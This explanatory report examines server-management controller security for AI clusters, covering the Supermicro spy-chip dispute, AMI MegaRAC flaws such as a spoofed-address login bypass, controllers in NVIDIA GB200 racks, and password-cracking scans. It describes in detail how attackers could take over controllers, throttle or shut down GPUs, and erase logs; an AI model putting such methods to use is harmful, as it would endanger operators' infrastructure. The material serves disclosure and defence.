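An audit of this kind is good at finding a chip that is on most boards and poor at finding one that is on a few. Suppose that a fraction p of all boards have the chip and an auditor examines n boards chosen at random. Even if the auditor never overlooks a chip, the probability of finding none is

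(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one board in 1,000 has the chip, an auditor who examines 100 boards will miss it about 90% of the time. The auditor would have to examine about 3,000 boards to reduce that chance to 5%. If agents had chosen boards meant for particular customers, a sample of any size from Supermicro's warehouse might contain none of them.

The audit is therefore evidence against large-scale tampering, but it cannot rule out a few altered boards. Bloomberg, however, had alleged tampering on a fairly large scale. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought that if agents had put chips on many boards, somebody would have published a photograph of a real one by then. He called the story plausible but did not believe it.

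### The 2021 report and the update site

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with a longer history of alleged tampering. Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021) summarises three incidents from it. In 2010, the US Defense Department allegedly found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start a server. In 2014, Intel allegedly discovered that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that fetched malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015, the FBI allegedly warned several companies about an extra chip on one manufacturer's servers.

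Journalists interpreted the 2010 incident differently. Data Center Dynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story* refers to "secret chips", whereas Vumetric described malicious code in the server's ordinary startup firmware. The difference matters because an investigator could find altered firmware by copying the contents of a flash chip, but would have to examine the board itself to find an added part.

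Data Center Dynamics also relayed a claim that the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012. Bloomberg now had sources who described FBI briefings they had received, but those briefings are evidence only of what the FBI suspected. Outsiders could not judge whether the FBI was right without seeing its evidence. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was also unconvinced.

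The claim about the update site has more support than the others because Supermicro acknowledged part of it. The company said an Intel employee had raised a question many years earlier, which Supermicro could not verify but took steps to address. It also said it had long since replaced the site with one that used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. Intel and Supermicro therefore probably discussed a possible problem, but Supermicro did not confirm that anyone put malware on the site or that the Chinese state was responsible.

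Such an attack would have been much simpler than adding a chip. Someone who broke into the site could replace a file there. Without HTTPS, someone who controlled part of the network between the site and the customer could also replace the file in transit. HTTPS prevents replacement in transit but does nothing against an intruder on the site. To protect against such an intruder, the server needs a sound signature check, and Supermicro's later mistakes show that these checks are hard to get right.

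### Hudson's chip

The dispute did not settle whether a chip like the one in Bloomberg's report could work. Supermicro's chief executive said it was "virtually impossible" for an outsider to add a device that could communicate with the controller, because the outsider would not know the board's full design. Trammell Hudson showed that this was wrong by building such a device, which he presented in *Modchips of the State*, a talk at a German hacker conference in December 2018.

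When a controller starts, it reads its firmware from a flash chip, bit by bit, over a data wire that passes through a small resistor. Hudson replaced the resistor with a programmable chip that could briefly cut the connection. This turned a 1 into a 0, but the chip could not turn a 0 into a 1, so it needed a stretch of data that was all 1s, which is what unused flash memory contains. To send the letter A (01000001), for example, the chip let two 1s through and cut the connection for the other six bits.

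Hudson found enough unused space for the attack in the part of the flash where the controller keeps its settings. As the controller read this space, the device changed the data into a file of commands, which one of the controller's startup programs then ran. He left the bootloader and kernel unchanged, so a startup check of those two parts alone would not have caught the attack.

The device worked about half the time in a software simulation and about once in 80 attempts on a real board. It was also slightly larger than the resistor it replaced. Hudson expected a well-funded team to solve both problems, which seems reasonable, since commercial processors already exist in sizes that would fit. He also found an easier attack on another manufacturer's board, where a debugging connection gave full control of the controller without a password.

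Others had reached similar conclusions. *The Tao of Hardware*, a paper from the Black Hat security conference, describes a rebuilt version of another tool from the NSA's catalogue, which used a small processor to send commands through a server's debugging port. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a chip with six pins could intercept the flash connection, using four for signals and two for power. However, that analysis relied on the chip's position in Bloomberg's picture, which could not show where a real chip had been. Hudson also thought the position was exactly right, but took it as a sign that Bloomberg had consulted someone with technical knowledge.

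NCC Group's *Much ado about hardware implants* asked why an attacker would add a chip, since many controllers at the time did not verify their firmware at startup and an attacker could just change the contents of the flash. A chip is harder to find, however. An inspector who reads the flash with separate equipment sees only genuine firmware, because Hudson's device changes the data after it leaves the flash. Recording the signals at the flash chip during startup does not reveal the change either. The inspector has to measure the signals at the controller's pins, which are hidden underneath it, or X-ray the board.

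A verifying state could therefore miss an implant of this kind even if it copied and compared the flash memory of every controller in a cluster. The operator could also install one much more easily than a spy in a factory could, because the servers are in its own building.

### Why a working chip is not evidence

Hudson said at the start of his talk that he did not know whether Bloomberg's story was true. His device showed that such a chip was possible, but it provided no evidence about whether Chinese agents had built one. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly told The Intercept that the attack was plausible but that Bloomberg had not shown it happened.

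Hudson thought a spy agency was unlikely to choose factory tampering. He had visited circuit-board factories in China to see what it would involve. Adding a chip that needed new wiring would require changes to the files that guide the drilling and etching, and a camera compares each finished layer with the design. Workers would have to insert a chip between the layers at a stage when they normally install no components, and the whole board would then have to pass an electrical test. Swapping an ordinary part for a lookalike during final assembly would be easier. One company told Hudson that the factory was certain to use cheap substitutes if nobody from the company was there to watch.

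The factory usually doesn't know which customer will get a standard board, so altered boards could go to customers who might discover the changes. Intercepting a parcel affects one chosen customer, who will struggle to work out who planted the implant if they find it. Hudson thought these differences made the NSA's method of intercepting parcels far better suited to hardware implants.

### What would have settled the matter

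The best evidence would have been a board with the chip still on it. A laboratory could X-ray the board and compare it with Supermicro's design and with other boards from the same batch. If it found a part that did not belong, it could start the board, record whether the part altered the controller's data, and then remove the part. A second laboratory, preferably one that both sides trusted, would need to repeat the work.

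An odd-looking part would not by itself prove tampering. Sophia D'Antoine of the security company River Loop took a Supermicro board apart and found a component on a spot meant for testing. An X-ray showed it was an ordinary inductor, a coil with no circuitry of its own. Supermicro also leaves empty spaces on its boards so it can sell several versions of one design, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which parts are suspicious.

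Investigators would also need records of who had held the board since it left the factory. Without them, investigators could not rule out that a third country added the chip during delivery or that the accuser added it afterwards. Even with complete records, a malicious chip would prove only that someone tampered with the board at the factory. Linking the tampering to the People's Liberation Army would take further evidence, such as a payment to a factory manager or the address to which the chip sent data.

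By this standard, the evidence for iLOBleed was much stronger, because other researchers could test what Amnpardaz published. Bloomberg may have had good reasons to protect its sources, but nobody else could check their claims without a board or a copy of the malicious code.

### Accusing another country's manufacturer

An unproven allegation badly harmed Supermicro. Its share price fell by 40%, according to *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report* (Sverdlik, 2018). According to Prucková, the company moved its manufacturing out of China even though its audit had found nothing. Some US government agencies continued to buy its products, reportedly for unclassified work. They may have disbelieved the allegation or thought the risk acceptable for those machines.

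Buying from another brand might not have protected a customer much. Supermicro told Fortune that nearly all server makers used the same contract manufacturers, so an agent in one factory could have tampered with several brands' boards.

The American suspicions of Huawei show how hard it is to prove such a charge, even with a spy agency's resources. The NSA hacked into the Chinese company's internal communications to look for links with the People's Liberation Army. The New York Times and Der Spiegel, which revealed the operation, cited no evidence of a link, but they may not have seen everything the NSA had, so this does not clear Huawei. A Huawei spokesperson pointed out that the Americans were doing what they had accused China of doing.

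A government with real evidence of tampering often has a reason to keep it secret, because publishing it could expose an informant or a method of surveillance. The accused company then has nothing specific to rebut, and it cannot prove that it never shipped an altered board by producing clean ones. Other governments will probably judge the accusation by how much they trust the accuser.

States that planned to inspect each other's AI clusters could reduce this problem by agreeing on a procedure before any dispute arose. Inspectors from both sides could choose boards at random, X-ray them together and seal some for a third party to examine later. The monitored state would want similar checks on arriving servers, especially those that had passed through a country whose intelligence service might have intercepted them.

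## AMI's MegaRAC firmware, shared by many server brands

Server brands that share a factory often share firmware too. AMI, an American company, licenses its MegaRAC controller firmware to server brands, which adapt it to their boards and release it under their own names. The buyer of an ASUS or Lenovo server may never see AMI's name. Outside researchers have found many flaws in MegaRAC since 2022, and attackers have exploited at least one of them.

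### The brands that use it

Eclypsium's *BMC&C* (2022) names 17 companies known to have used MegaRAC: AMD, Ampere Computing, ARM, ASRock, ASUS, Dell EMC, Gigabyte, Hitachi Vantara, HPE, Huawei, Inspur, Lenovo, NetApp, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Quanta and Tyan. Most of them also depend on ASPEED for the chip that runs the firmware.

A company on this list does not necessarily use MegaRAC in all its products. HPE puts its own iLO in ProLiant servers but used AMI's firmware in the Cray XD670, a server for high-performance computing. Dell has its own iDRAC but used MegaRAC in some of its switches.

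An operator in China who buys only Chinese brands, such as Huawei or Inspur, could still end up with firmware written by an American company. Inspur told Eclypsium that the 2022 flaws did not affect it, which may mean its version differed from the others. AMI's firmware is also common in new AI hardware. AMI (2025) says MegaRAC is "fully integrated" across platforms with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs.

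### The stolen source code

In 2021 criminals attacked Gigabyte with ransomware, stole confidential files that included AMI source code, and posted them on their leak site. Moore attributes the breach to the RansomExx group.

Eclypsium heard about the files in August 2022, when they had been online for more than a year. Its July 2023 sequel to *BMC&C* explains why few people may have managed to use them. The criminals had split the archive into parts and forgotten to link the last one. Eclypsium's researchers realized it was missing because all the parts they had were the same size, and the last part is normally smaller. They guessed the missing file's address and wrote a script to cope with a very unreliable download. Since criminals might be searching the code for flaws, the researchers decided to search it too.

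The leak probably saved attackers time, but they could have managed without it. Eclypsium points out that brands do not encrypt MegaRAC firmware, so a specialist can work out much of the code from an ordinary update file. An attacker with the source code would also still need a brand's signing key to sign firmware as that brand.

### The flaws of 2022 and 2023

Eclypsium disclosed five flaws in MegaRAC in December 2022 and January 2023. The most serious, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, let anyone with even the least privileged account take full control of the controller's Linux system. Another was a built-in account with full control and a default password. The researchers found the password's hash in the firmware, cracked it, and then discovered that others had mentioned the password online as early as 2014.

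The 2023 article described two more flaws. CVE-2023-34329 let an attacker skip the login by faking part of a request. CVE-2023-34330 came from a developer tool that accepted code and ran it with full privileges. AMI had not meant the tool to be available on customers' servers, but it was on by default. By combining the two flaws, an attacker who could reach the controller over the network could run any code on it without a password.

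Eclypsium researcher Vlad Babkin demonstrated that an attacker could then use a script of about three lines to keep a server from starting. He describes it in the podcast episode *BTS #54* (Eclypsium, 2025). The script switched the server off every 10 seconds, before it could load its BIOS, and pressing the power button did not help. Babkin said it would not be hard to lock administrators out of the controller as well, or to make the script wait for a chosen date and spread to other controllers on the management network, though he did not demonstrate the spreading. After such an attack, the owner would have to shut down all the infected servers at the same time and rewrite their flash chips, since a repaired server would otherwise be reinfected.

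Eclypsium also warned that attackers could destroy hardware. It cited other researchers who had ruined two Intel Xeon processors, designed for 1.52 volts, by raising the voltage to 2.84. Eclypsium did not report trying this on a server with MegaRAC, so the evidence for this warning is weaker than the evidence for the shutdown.

### NVIDIA's review

NVIDIA's DGX servers run AMI's firmware, so NVIDIA had its own reasons to examine it. A research group called SCADA StrangeLove had already found nine flaws in the firmware, according to SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors*.

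Alexander Tereshkin, who later found the first Supermicro signature flaw, led NVIDIA's review and presented it with his colleague Adam Zabrocki at DEF CON in 2023. NVIDIA calls the work recent in its article about the review, but the article seems to date from mid-2025, since Pinkston (2025) summarised it in *Enhancing Data Center Security* on 5 June 2025. The team had only a copy of the firmware, without the source code. It found 18 flaws and developed nine working exploits for them.

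One flaw revealed account names. At login, the controller compared the submitted name with the real one character by character and stopped at the first difference, so a name with more correct characters at the start took slightly longer to reject. The researchers could work out a valid name by measuring these delays, then request the password hash that IPMI gives out before login. They also found that the controller encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys next to them.

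Another flaw let an attacker take control during login. Like iLO 4, the controller copied text into memory without checking its length. NVIDIA says this was easy to exploit because the firmware lacked protections that most modern systems have, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

The NVIDIA team studied mainly IPMI, while Eclypsium studied Redfish, and Babkin says attackers can combine the flaws they found. An attacker could use a Redfish flaw to create an administrator account and then use one that NVIDIA found to take over the controller's Linux system. He also suspects that some brands never fixed certain flaws because the official descriptions made them sound minor. One description mentioned only a leaked password, but a skilled attacker could use the same flaw to run commands.

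### How CVE-2024-54085 bypassed the login

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes CVE-2024-54085, another way to bypass MegaRAC's login, which the company disclosed in March 2025.

A program on the host can send Redfish commands to the controller over a network link inside the server. MegaRAC has a setting that lets the host do this without logging in. When it is on, the controller has to distinguish requests on this internal link from requests that arrive over the outside network.

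MegaRAC uses the address at which a Redfish request arrived to decide whether to require a login, because the controller has a separate address on the internal link. A web server on the controller adds a line stating that address to each request, then passes the request to the program that handles Redfish. If the line contains the internal address, the program skips the login.

However, a sender could also put such a line in the request. The web server left it in place and added the true address after it, and the Redfish program read only the first address. A stranger on the network could therefore pass for the host by writing the internal address there. Eclypsium used this to create an administrator account on an HPE Cray XD670 with what was then the newest firmware.

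The iLO 4 login flaw of 2017 also let an attacker impersonate the host. Requiring the host to log in like any other user would have prevented both attacks. Babkin says that many recent controllers let the owner disable the host's passwordless access, which may block the MegaRAC attack even before the owner installs a patch.

AMI's fix had stopped the 2023 login flaw, but the new flaw was so similar that Eclypsium's tests for the two differ by essentially one line. Eclypsium could not tell whether the fix had been incomplete or a later change had caused the new flaw.

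Eclypsium found the flaw in three products, with varying certainty. It tested the Cray XD670 on real hardware and in an emulator, tested the ASUS RS720A-E11-RS24U only in an emulator, and relied on reading the code for an ASRock Rack device. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also lists nine NetApp products. Under version 4 of CVSS, the standard scoring system, Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 for a controller on the open internet and 9.4 for one that an attacker can reach only from a neighbouring network.

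### What is known of the attacks

When The Hacker News (2025) reported the flaw in March, there was no evidence that anybody had used it in an attack. On 25 June CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first flaw in a baseboard management controller to be listed.

Attackers had broken into controllers before then. The iLOBleed attacks came years earlier, and Moore also lists a 2018 ransomware campaign called JungleSec. CISA's listing is good evidence that somebody exploited the MegaRAC flaw, because the agency checks reports of attacks before it adds an entry. But CISA did not name an attacker or victim in the entry, and Eclypsium did not know what the attackers had done once they were in.

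Eclypsium's staff could only guess who was responsible. The podcast's host had asked a language model and got Chinese state hacking groups as a suggestion, and a colleague thought ransomware gangs would also be interested.

The number of servers at risk is also unclear. In March 2025 Eclypsium used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find about 1,000 possibly vulnerable controllers. In July Eclypsium staff estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 MegaRAC controllers were online, including some that Shodan had labelled as decoys meant to attract attackers. That is a small part of the 83,659 controllers of all makes that Moore found on the public internet in 2026.

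These counts leave out almost all the servers in well-run data centres, because their controllers are on private networks that a search engine can't reach. Babkin estimated that a medium-sized data centre has at least 50,000 servers. An attacker who took over one administrator's computer might reach all of them, and could use the same short request on each. An AI cluster could therefore lose thousands of servers at once even if none of its controllers were on the internet.

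### One patch from AMI to the operator

AMI cannot install a fix on a customer's server. It sends corrected code to the brands, and each brand adds the correction to its own version of the firmware, tests it and releases an update. The operator then has to take servers out of service to install the update.

HPE corrected the Cray XD670's firmware in version 1.19, which Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025) dates to 29 January 2025. AMI's patches were public by 11 March, so AMI had probably given HPE the correction in advance. But Eclypsium's March article still described version 1.17 as the latest, so HPE may have finished version 1.19 some time before customers could get it.

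Operators then learned of the vulnerability at different times. In *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray XD670 Servers* (2025), the UAE Cyber Security Council told them on 18 March to install version 1.19. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gave similar advice in *HPE security advisory (AV25-205)* (2025) on 10 April, the day after HPE published its own advisory.

Other brands took longer than HPE. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) appeared on 25 April, 45 days after AMI's patches, and said that corrected firmware "will be available" on the company's product pages. On the same day, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Vulnerability in ASUS Servers* (2025) warned owners of ASUS machines.

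CISA listed the flaw two months later and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product. An agency that fixed it on the deadline would have left its servers vulnerable for 127 days after AMI released its patches. The flaw had existed since at least August 2024, the date of a MegaRAC version in which Eclypsium found it.

An earlier patch took about as long. When Eclypsium updated its first article at the end of January 2023, NVIDIA still planned to release its fix in May, five months after the first three flaws became public.

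Version numbers make it harder to tell whether a server still needs the patch. According to NVD, AMI fixed the flaw in MegaRAC versions 12.7 and 13.5. Gigabyte's fixed versions include 12.61.12, 12.61.35 and 12.83.51, depending on the board, and an owner could easily mistake 12.61 for an older version than 12.7. Some brands also change the look of the controller's web page, so the owner may not realise that a server runs MegaRAC.

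Babkin said that the only precise way to test for the flaw was to try the attack. In July 2025 Eclypsium published a small program that tries it, because attackers already knew the method. Owners who rely on commercial scanners may have waited longer, since Tenable's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Authentication Bypass by Spoofing Vulnerability (CVE-2024-54085)* lists a check that was still in development on 22 July 2026.

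Some servers will probably never get the patch because their makers no longer support them. New servers can also have the flaw if the brand installed the firmware before the fix came out and the machine then sat in a warehouse. An operator building an AI cluster should therefore update and test the controllers before connecting them to the management network.

### What AMI itself could do

Someone could also use AMI's position in the supply chain to add a flaw deliberately, because the brand's signature on the finished firmware would cover AMI's code too. Brands could examine the code before signing it, but more than a dozen missed the login flaw of 2025, and a deliberate flaw could look just as accidental. Open-source firmware lets more people look for such flaws, but it can also spread them between brands.

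There is no evidence that AMI has ever done this, and Eclypsium praised how quickly and openly the company handled its reports. A deliberate flaw would also be risky, because an enemy could find it and use it against servers in AMI's own country.

A government that found an unpublished flaw first could use it against other countries' clusters without AMI's help. It could do so for as long as it kept the discovery secret, and for months afterwards against operators who were slow to patch. Under a monitoring agreement, a dishonest operator with an unpatched controller could also blame false records on an unknown intruder, and inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise.

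## Management controllers in GPU servers and how exposed they are

NVIDIA's older DGX servers run AMI's firmware on their management controllers. The controllers in its newer GB200 racks appear to run the open-source OpenBMC, and there are many more of them. Each one is another device to secure, and some can change how a GPU runs.

### The controllers in a GB200 rack

NVIDIA's DGX GB200 user guide (2025) describes a rack with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Each compute tray is a flat server with four GPUs and two of NVIDIA's Grace processors. Nine other trays hold the switches for NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs.

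Each compute tray has two management controllers. The BMC manages the tray as a whole, and a second controller, which NVIDIA calls the HMC, manages the boards that carry the GPUs. In the DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, the two controllers are on separate trays. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* lists the BMC on the motherboard tray, next to the main processors, and the HMC on the GPU tray. Other companies' GPU boards can have the same arrangement. A DMTF presentation shows a standard GPU board with its own "accelerator management controller", which receives Redfish commands from a controller elsewhere in the server.

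In the GB200, administrators send commands for the HMC to the BMC's network address. Someone who controlled the BMC's firmware might therefore be able to alter the commands going to the GPU boards and the readings that come back.

Each compute tray also has two BlueField-3 cards, which are network cards with their own processors. One port on each card carries storage traffic, and another connects to the network administrators use to set up and manage the tray. Each card also has its own BMC with a separate management port. NVIDIA says this BMC can restart the card, monitor its temperature and power, and send it a new boot image. If the card accepted an altered image, an intruder could run software on a device that handles the tray's training data.

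The NVLink switch trays have BMCs too. NVIDIA explains that some cloud companies require this, because they want to manage a switch separately from the switch's own operating system. Adding up the controllers in the rack gives

18 × (1 BMC + 1 HMC + 2 BlueField BMCs) + 9 switch BMCs = 81.

ASPEED's figure of 71 for a typical GB300 rack is a little lower, perhaps because many of those racks have fewer network cards.

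ASPEED probably makes many of the management controllers in GPU servers, since it counts them in its sales forecasts. There is better evidence about the firmware, which on NVIDIA's systems appears to be based on OpenBMC. The default password in NVIDIA's sample commands for the GB200 is a variant of the name "OpenBMC", and the project's public change log shows NVIDIA engineers adding code that reads a GPU's power, energy, temperature and voltage. Kerner, who covered Moore's DEF CON talk for Network World, reports that BlueField also runs OpenBMC. Another brand's server with the same GPUs may have different firmware on its host board, such as AMI's.

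The BMCs in the rack connect to a single management network through two switches. An administrator runs the rack from a computer called the head node, which can reach every BMC and the power shelves. The head node also connects to the company's wider network and, if the owner allows it, to the internet. An outsider who broke into the head node could reach the BMCs even though none of them is directly connected to the internet.

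### What the controllers can do to a GPU

The controllers report each GPU's power draw, total energy use, and temperature. NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a reference for the company's power management software, gives the commands for reading these values. Anyone with access to the readings can tell roughly when a cluster is busy. The controllers also list the GPUs by position and report each part's firmware version.

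Management controllers can also limit a GPU's power. On the older DGX H100, the software divides a server's power budget among the GPUs as a group, the CPUs and the memory. On the B200 and GB200, it can set a limit for each GPU. In NVIDIA's example for the B200, the normal limit is 700 watts, and an administrator can set it anywhere from 200 to 1,000 watts.

GPU power limits exist to save electricity and prevent overloads, but an intruder could use them for sabotage. A GPU with a low power limit keeps working, but more slowly. In a large training run, the GPUs regularly wait for each other to exchange results, so one slow GPU can delay many others. The owner might suspect a cooling problem or a faulty part for some time before checking the power limit.

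Switching a tray off is simpler and more noticeable. The GB200's BMC can cut the host's power without waiting for the operating system to shut down, simulate unplugging the power cord, and keep the tray off after a power failure. These commands affect all four GPUs in the tray. Force-restarting the HMC can also restart the host or lose data, and NVIDIA advises against it except in an emergency.

The controllers also deliver the GPU's firmware. Lenovo tells customers that updating the HMC on its compute trays also updates the processor and GPU firmware. NVIDIA supplies separate signed packages for a GB200 tray's BMC and its HMC, and the HMC package in its 2026 release notes includes GPU firmware. For the newer GB300, NVIDIA offers the HMC package with or without the host's BIOS. So a company that buys its servers from Lenovo still depends on NVIDIA for some of their most important firmware.

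New GPU firmware on the B200 takes effect only after a power cycle, and some other parts need the mains power cut briefly. An update therefore cannot silently change the firmware during a training job, but it can take effect at the next restart. Large clusters restart servers often enough that this is only a modest obstacle.

The GB200 has a hardware write-protection setting that should block unwanted changes to important components. NVIDIA recommends turning it on after each update. But an administrator can turn it off with a single command to the BMC, so it protects better against accidents than against someone who has taken over an administrator account. An administrator can also clear the event logs of the BMC and the HMC, and erase the storage that holds the system journal.

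NVIDIA can also receive controller data through its support service. When a tray has a complicated fault, the operator can run NVDEBUG, a program that packs the controller's logs, firmware versions, hardware inventory and health data into one file to send to NVIDIA. As with HPE's health logs, the operator starts the process and can decline to send the file.

### Attacks from a component

Someone could also attack the controller from inside the server. The BMC communicates with GPUs, network cards and power supplies over a shared management link, using a protocol called MCTP. It requests a description from each part, and the reply includes the length of its data. Moore found that the controllers he studied checked only whether a part was on the link, and that some of their programs copied too much data if the length in the reply was false.

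An attacker could exploit this through a counterfeit or second-hand part, or a network card with altered firmware, without a password or access to the management network. This is harder than guessing a password, because someone first has to get the part into the server. But a GPU rack has many parts, and operators replace them often, so an owner who buys the BMC from one trusted source and the spare parts from several others has reason to worry.

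### Confidential computing

No function in NVIDIA's command list copies data out of a GPU's memory, so an intruder who wanted a model's weights would have to go through the host or install altered firmware on the GPU. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode meant to block the route through the host. In this mode, the GPU keeps other devices out of its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the host. The host's processors have to protect their own memory in a similar way, because the data passes through them first.

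If both protections work, a controller that can read the host's memory should get mostly encrypted data. The customer can also request an attestation report of the GPU's firmware before sending anything valuable.

The mode does much less to protect availability. A BMC can still switch off a tray whose memory is encrypted, and it can still measure the tray's power draw. The mode also gives little protection against NVIDIA, which designs the GPU, signs its firmware and provides the keys behind the attestation report. It suits a customer who rents GPUs and distrusts the data center operator.

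### The cost of keeping them up to date

NVIDIA fixes flaws in these controllers through ordinary firmware releases, such as the one it issued for the B200 in July 2026. The highlights in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* include "security updates for HGX B200" (HGX is NVIDIA's name for the board that carries the GPUs). For the host's BMC, the highlights list only a fix for a small memory leak and better performance and stability.

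Installing the whole release takes about 80 to 96 minutes per server, depending on whether the updates to the motherboard tray run in parallel. Updating the BMC alone takes almost 25 minutes. An operator can update many servers at once but must take them out of use, and idle GPUs are expensive. This gives operators a reason to put off updates whose security benefit they cannot easily judge.

### The login weakness known since 2013

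In 2013, Dan Farmer made public a weakness in the IPMI 2.0 login that may let an intruder in without a flaw in the firmware. A controller that follows the standard gives out a password hash before login, which an attacker can use to test guesses without setting off a login alarm.

NVIDIA points out that the attacker must know a valid username, but finding one is seldom difficult. Rapid7 (2013) published the main brands' default usernames and passwords. Of the brands on the list, only HP gave each machine a random password. In 2026 Moore found at least 1,442 Dell controllers still using the default password from that list.

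A controller that supports the IPMI login also has to store passwords in a recoverable form, because it needs the password itself to calculate the checksum. An intruder who gets into one controller can therefore read its passwords and try them on all the others. Most websites instead keep only a hash, which is hard to turn back into the password.

Supermicro gave up its shared factory password to comply with a Californian law, SB-327, and now prints a different one on a sticker on each server. Help Net Security quotes the company's specification, in which the password is exactly ten capital letters. That allows

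26¹⁰ ≈ 141 trillion

passwords, which is why eight GPUs would need only about an hour to try them all. HPE's factory passwords are shorter still, and a server with eight GPUs recovered one in 32 seconds.

Longer passwords would easily solve this problem. Each extra letter multiplies the time needed to crack a password by 26, so at the same speed a twelve-letter password would take about 28 days and a fourteen-letter one about 52 years. Supermicro has said it will consider longer passwords, or a wider choice of characters, for future hardware. Owners can also replace the factory password or turn off IPMI. NVIDIA gives the command for turning off IPMI on the GB200 and recommends doing so if the owner does not need it.

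### Lava's scan

Lava used Shodan on 6 May 2026 to count 36,872 exposed controllers, 24,650 of which gave out the checksum. According to The Hacker News, more than 14,000 of the 36,872 were in the United States, and most of the others were in Germany, China, the Netherlands and Britain.

In 6,240 cases, the controller accepted an empty username and had a weak password. In another 2,340, an account with an ordinary name such as "root" had a password from a public word list. Together these are about 35% of the controllers that returned a checksum.

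Lava then tested two neighbouring addresses belonging to an American company that rents out whole GPU servers. The company's published rules allowed such tests. Both machines had current Supermicro boards, and Lava recovered a factory password from each. BTW Media notes that Lava's researchers did not log in. They told the company the same day, and the company then closed off the two controllers.

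This is good evidence that a company in the AI business had made a basic mistake on modern hardware, but poor evidence of how common the mistake is, because Lava chose two addresses at one unnamed company. BTW Media also cautions that the figure of 36,872 counts addresses at a single moment, not data centres or customers.

Some of Lava's 24,650 addresses may have been decoys, but probably only a few. Moore classed 22% of the devices in his scan as decoys and excluded them from further tests, and he still found almost as many controllers with the checksum weakness as Lava did.

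### How runZero studied the controllers

Moore co-founded runZero, which sells software for finding devices on a network. The company searched for new flaws as well as counting controllers with old ones, so its study went further than Lava's. Moore presented the study at two conferences in August 2026, after about a month of intensive work with AI models.

He collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and unpacked them. For 33 of the vendors, he could recover a complete set of files using ordinary tools and no secret keys. He used software to turn the machine code into something closer to source code, and had AI models search it for mistakes. He tested promising leads in an emulator, a program that imitates the controller's hardware, and some of them on real servers. Finally, he used a scanner to estimate how many controllers had each weakness.

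The models processed 38 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that they read and write. They wrote only 161 million of these, and the rest was mostly material they read repeatedly. They used half of the total to measure how common the flaws were and only 6% to develop ways to exploit them.

Moore also compared eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, on one part of HPE's iLO 4 firmware. For 12 items, he checked their answers against the code. All eight models reported six of these items, but two appeared in only one model's answers. Some models exaggerated a flaw or described a security check that the firmware did not contain.

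Moore used agreement between models to filter out false reports, but in his own test a strict filter of this kind would also have discarded the two items that only one model reported. Trusting a piece of firmware because one model classified it as safe would be even riskier, since some models reported protections that did not exist.

Most of the work was checking leads. The team raised 620 while reviewing the firmware, and Moore says most were wrong. He ended up with 123 confirmed findings.

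### What runZero found

The 123 findings concern 31 vendors, though press accounts can give the impression that they concern only eight. Eight is the number of vendors covered by the 35 security notices that Moore has drafted so far. Some of the findings concern products other than BMCs. Lantronix, which makes equipment for reaching machines over serial cables, accounts for 11 findings, and Eaton, which makes power equipment, for nine.

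Moore rated 23 of the findings critical or high, and the other 100 medium, low or merely informative. Most are useful only to someone who already has a password. But he also put together four attacks that need no password at all, on three vendors' firmware, and these are largely responsible for his most striking result. He counted the devices that an attacker could easily take over using flaws known before the study, and then counted them again with the new flaws included:

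| Devices | What counts as easy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public internet | No password needed | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Public internet | Also weak or factory passwords | 8% | 21% |
| Internal networks | No password needed | 8.3% | 29.2% |
| Internal networks | Also weak or factory passwords | 12% | 30% |

The figures come from two versions of Moore's talk. They are not fully consistent, since counting more kinds of weakness should not lower the result for the public internet (21%). He probably used slightly different data or rules for the two versions, but both show the same large increase.

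Tens of thousands of controllers already had the flaws before Moore's study made them known. A government or criminal group that had found them earlier could have been using them for years, and owners would have had no warning from the old percentages.

Kerner reports that exposure was worse on internal networks than on the public internet, which was clearly true of the old flaws. Much of the gap in the new total arises because Moore's public figures include the decoys, while his internal sample has none. Excluding the decoys raises the public share from 22.9% to about 29%, almost exactly the internal figure.

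Other people cannot yet check much of this because runZero is withholding technical details until the vendors have had time to prepare fixes. Moore tested real hardware from only two manufacturers, nine servers in all, and relied on reading code and on emulation for most vendors. He has published his scanner, OOBscan, so owners can test their own machines.

runZero's list of eight affected products includes OpenBMC but not NVIDIA. Moore includes BlueField-3 among his highlighted results, and the shared code may put other NVIDIA controllers at risk.

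Lava and runZero sell security products and benefit when companies worry about their controllers. The runZero notice that announces the flaws also tells customers how to find affected devices with its product. This calls for some caution about phrases such as "trivially exploitable", but less about the basic counts, which agree closely.

### What the counts mean for an AI cluster

Neither company's total shows how many GPU servers are exposed, but Moore found some. According to Kerner, they included machines with a million dollars' worth of GPUs whose controllers anyone could open through a web page without a password.

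The public counts also leave out well-run AI clusters, whose controllers are on private networks. People who leave a controller reachable from the internet are probably less careful in other ways too, so their passwords and firmware are likely to be worse than average. Neither 22.9% nor 29% is therefore a reliable estimate for the clusters of the largest AI companies.

Moore's internal sample is more relevant to GPU servers, but it is also limited. It covers about 130,000 controllers on the networks of runZero's customers, and most of those networks are not AI clusters. It does show that many owners rely on a private network to protect insecure controllers. An intruder who got onto these networks could take over nearly a third of the controllers without a password.

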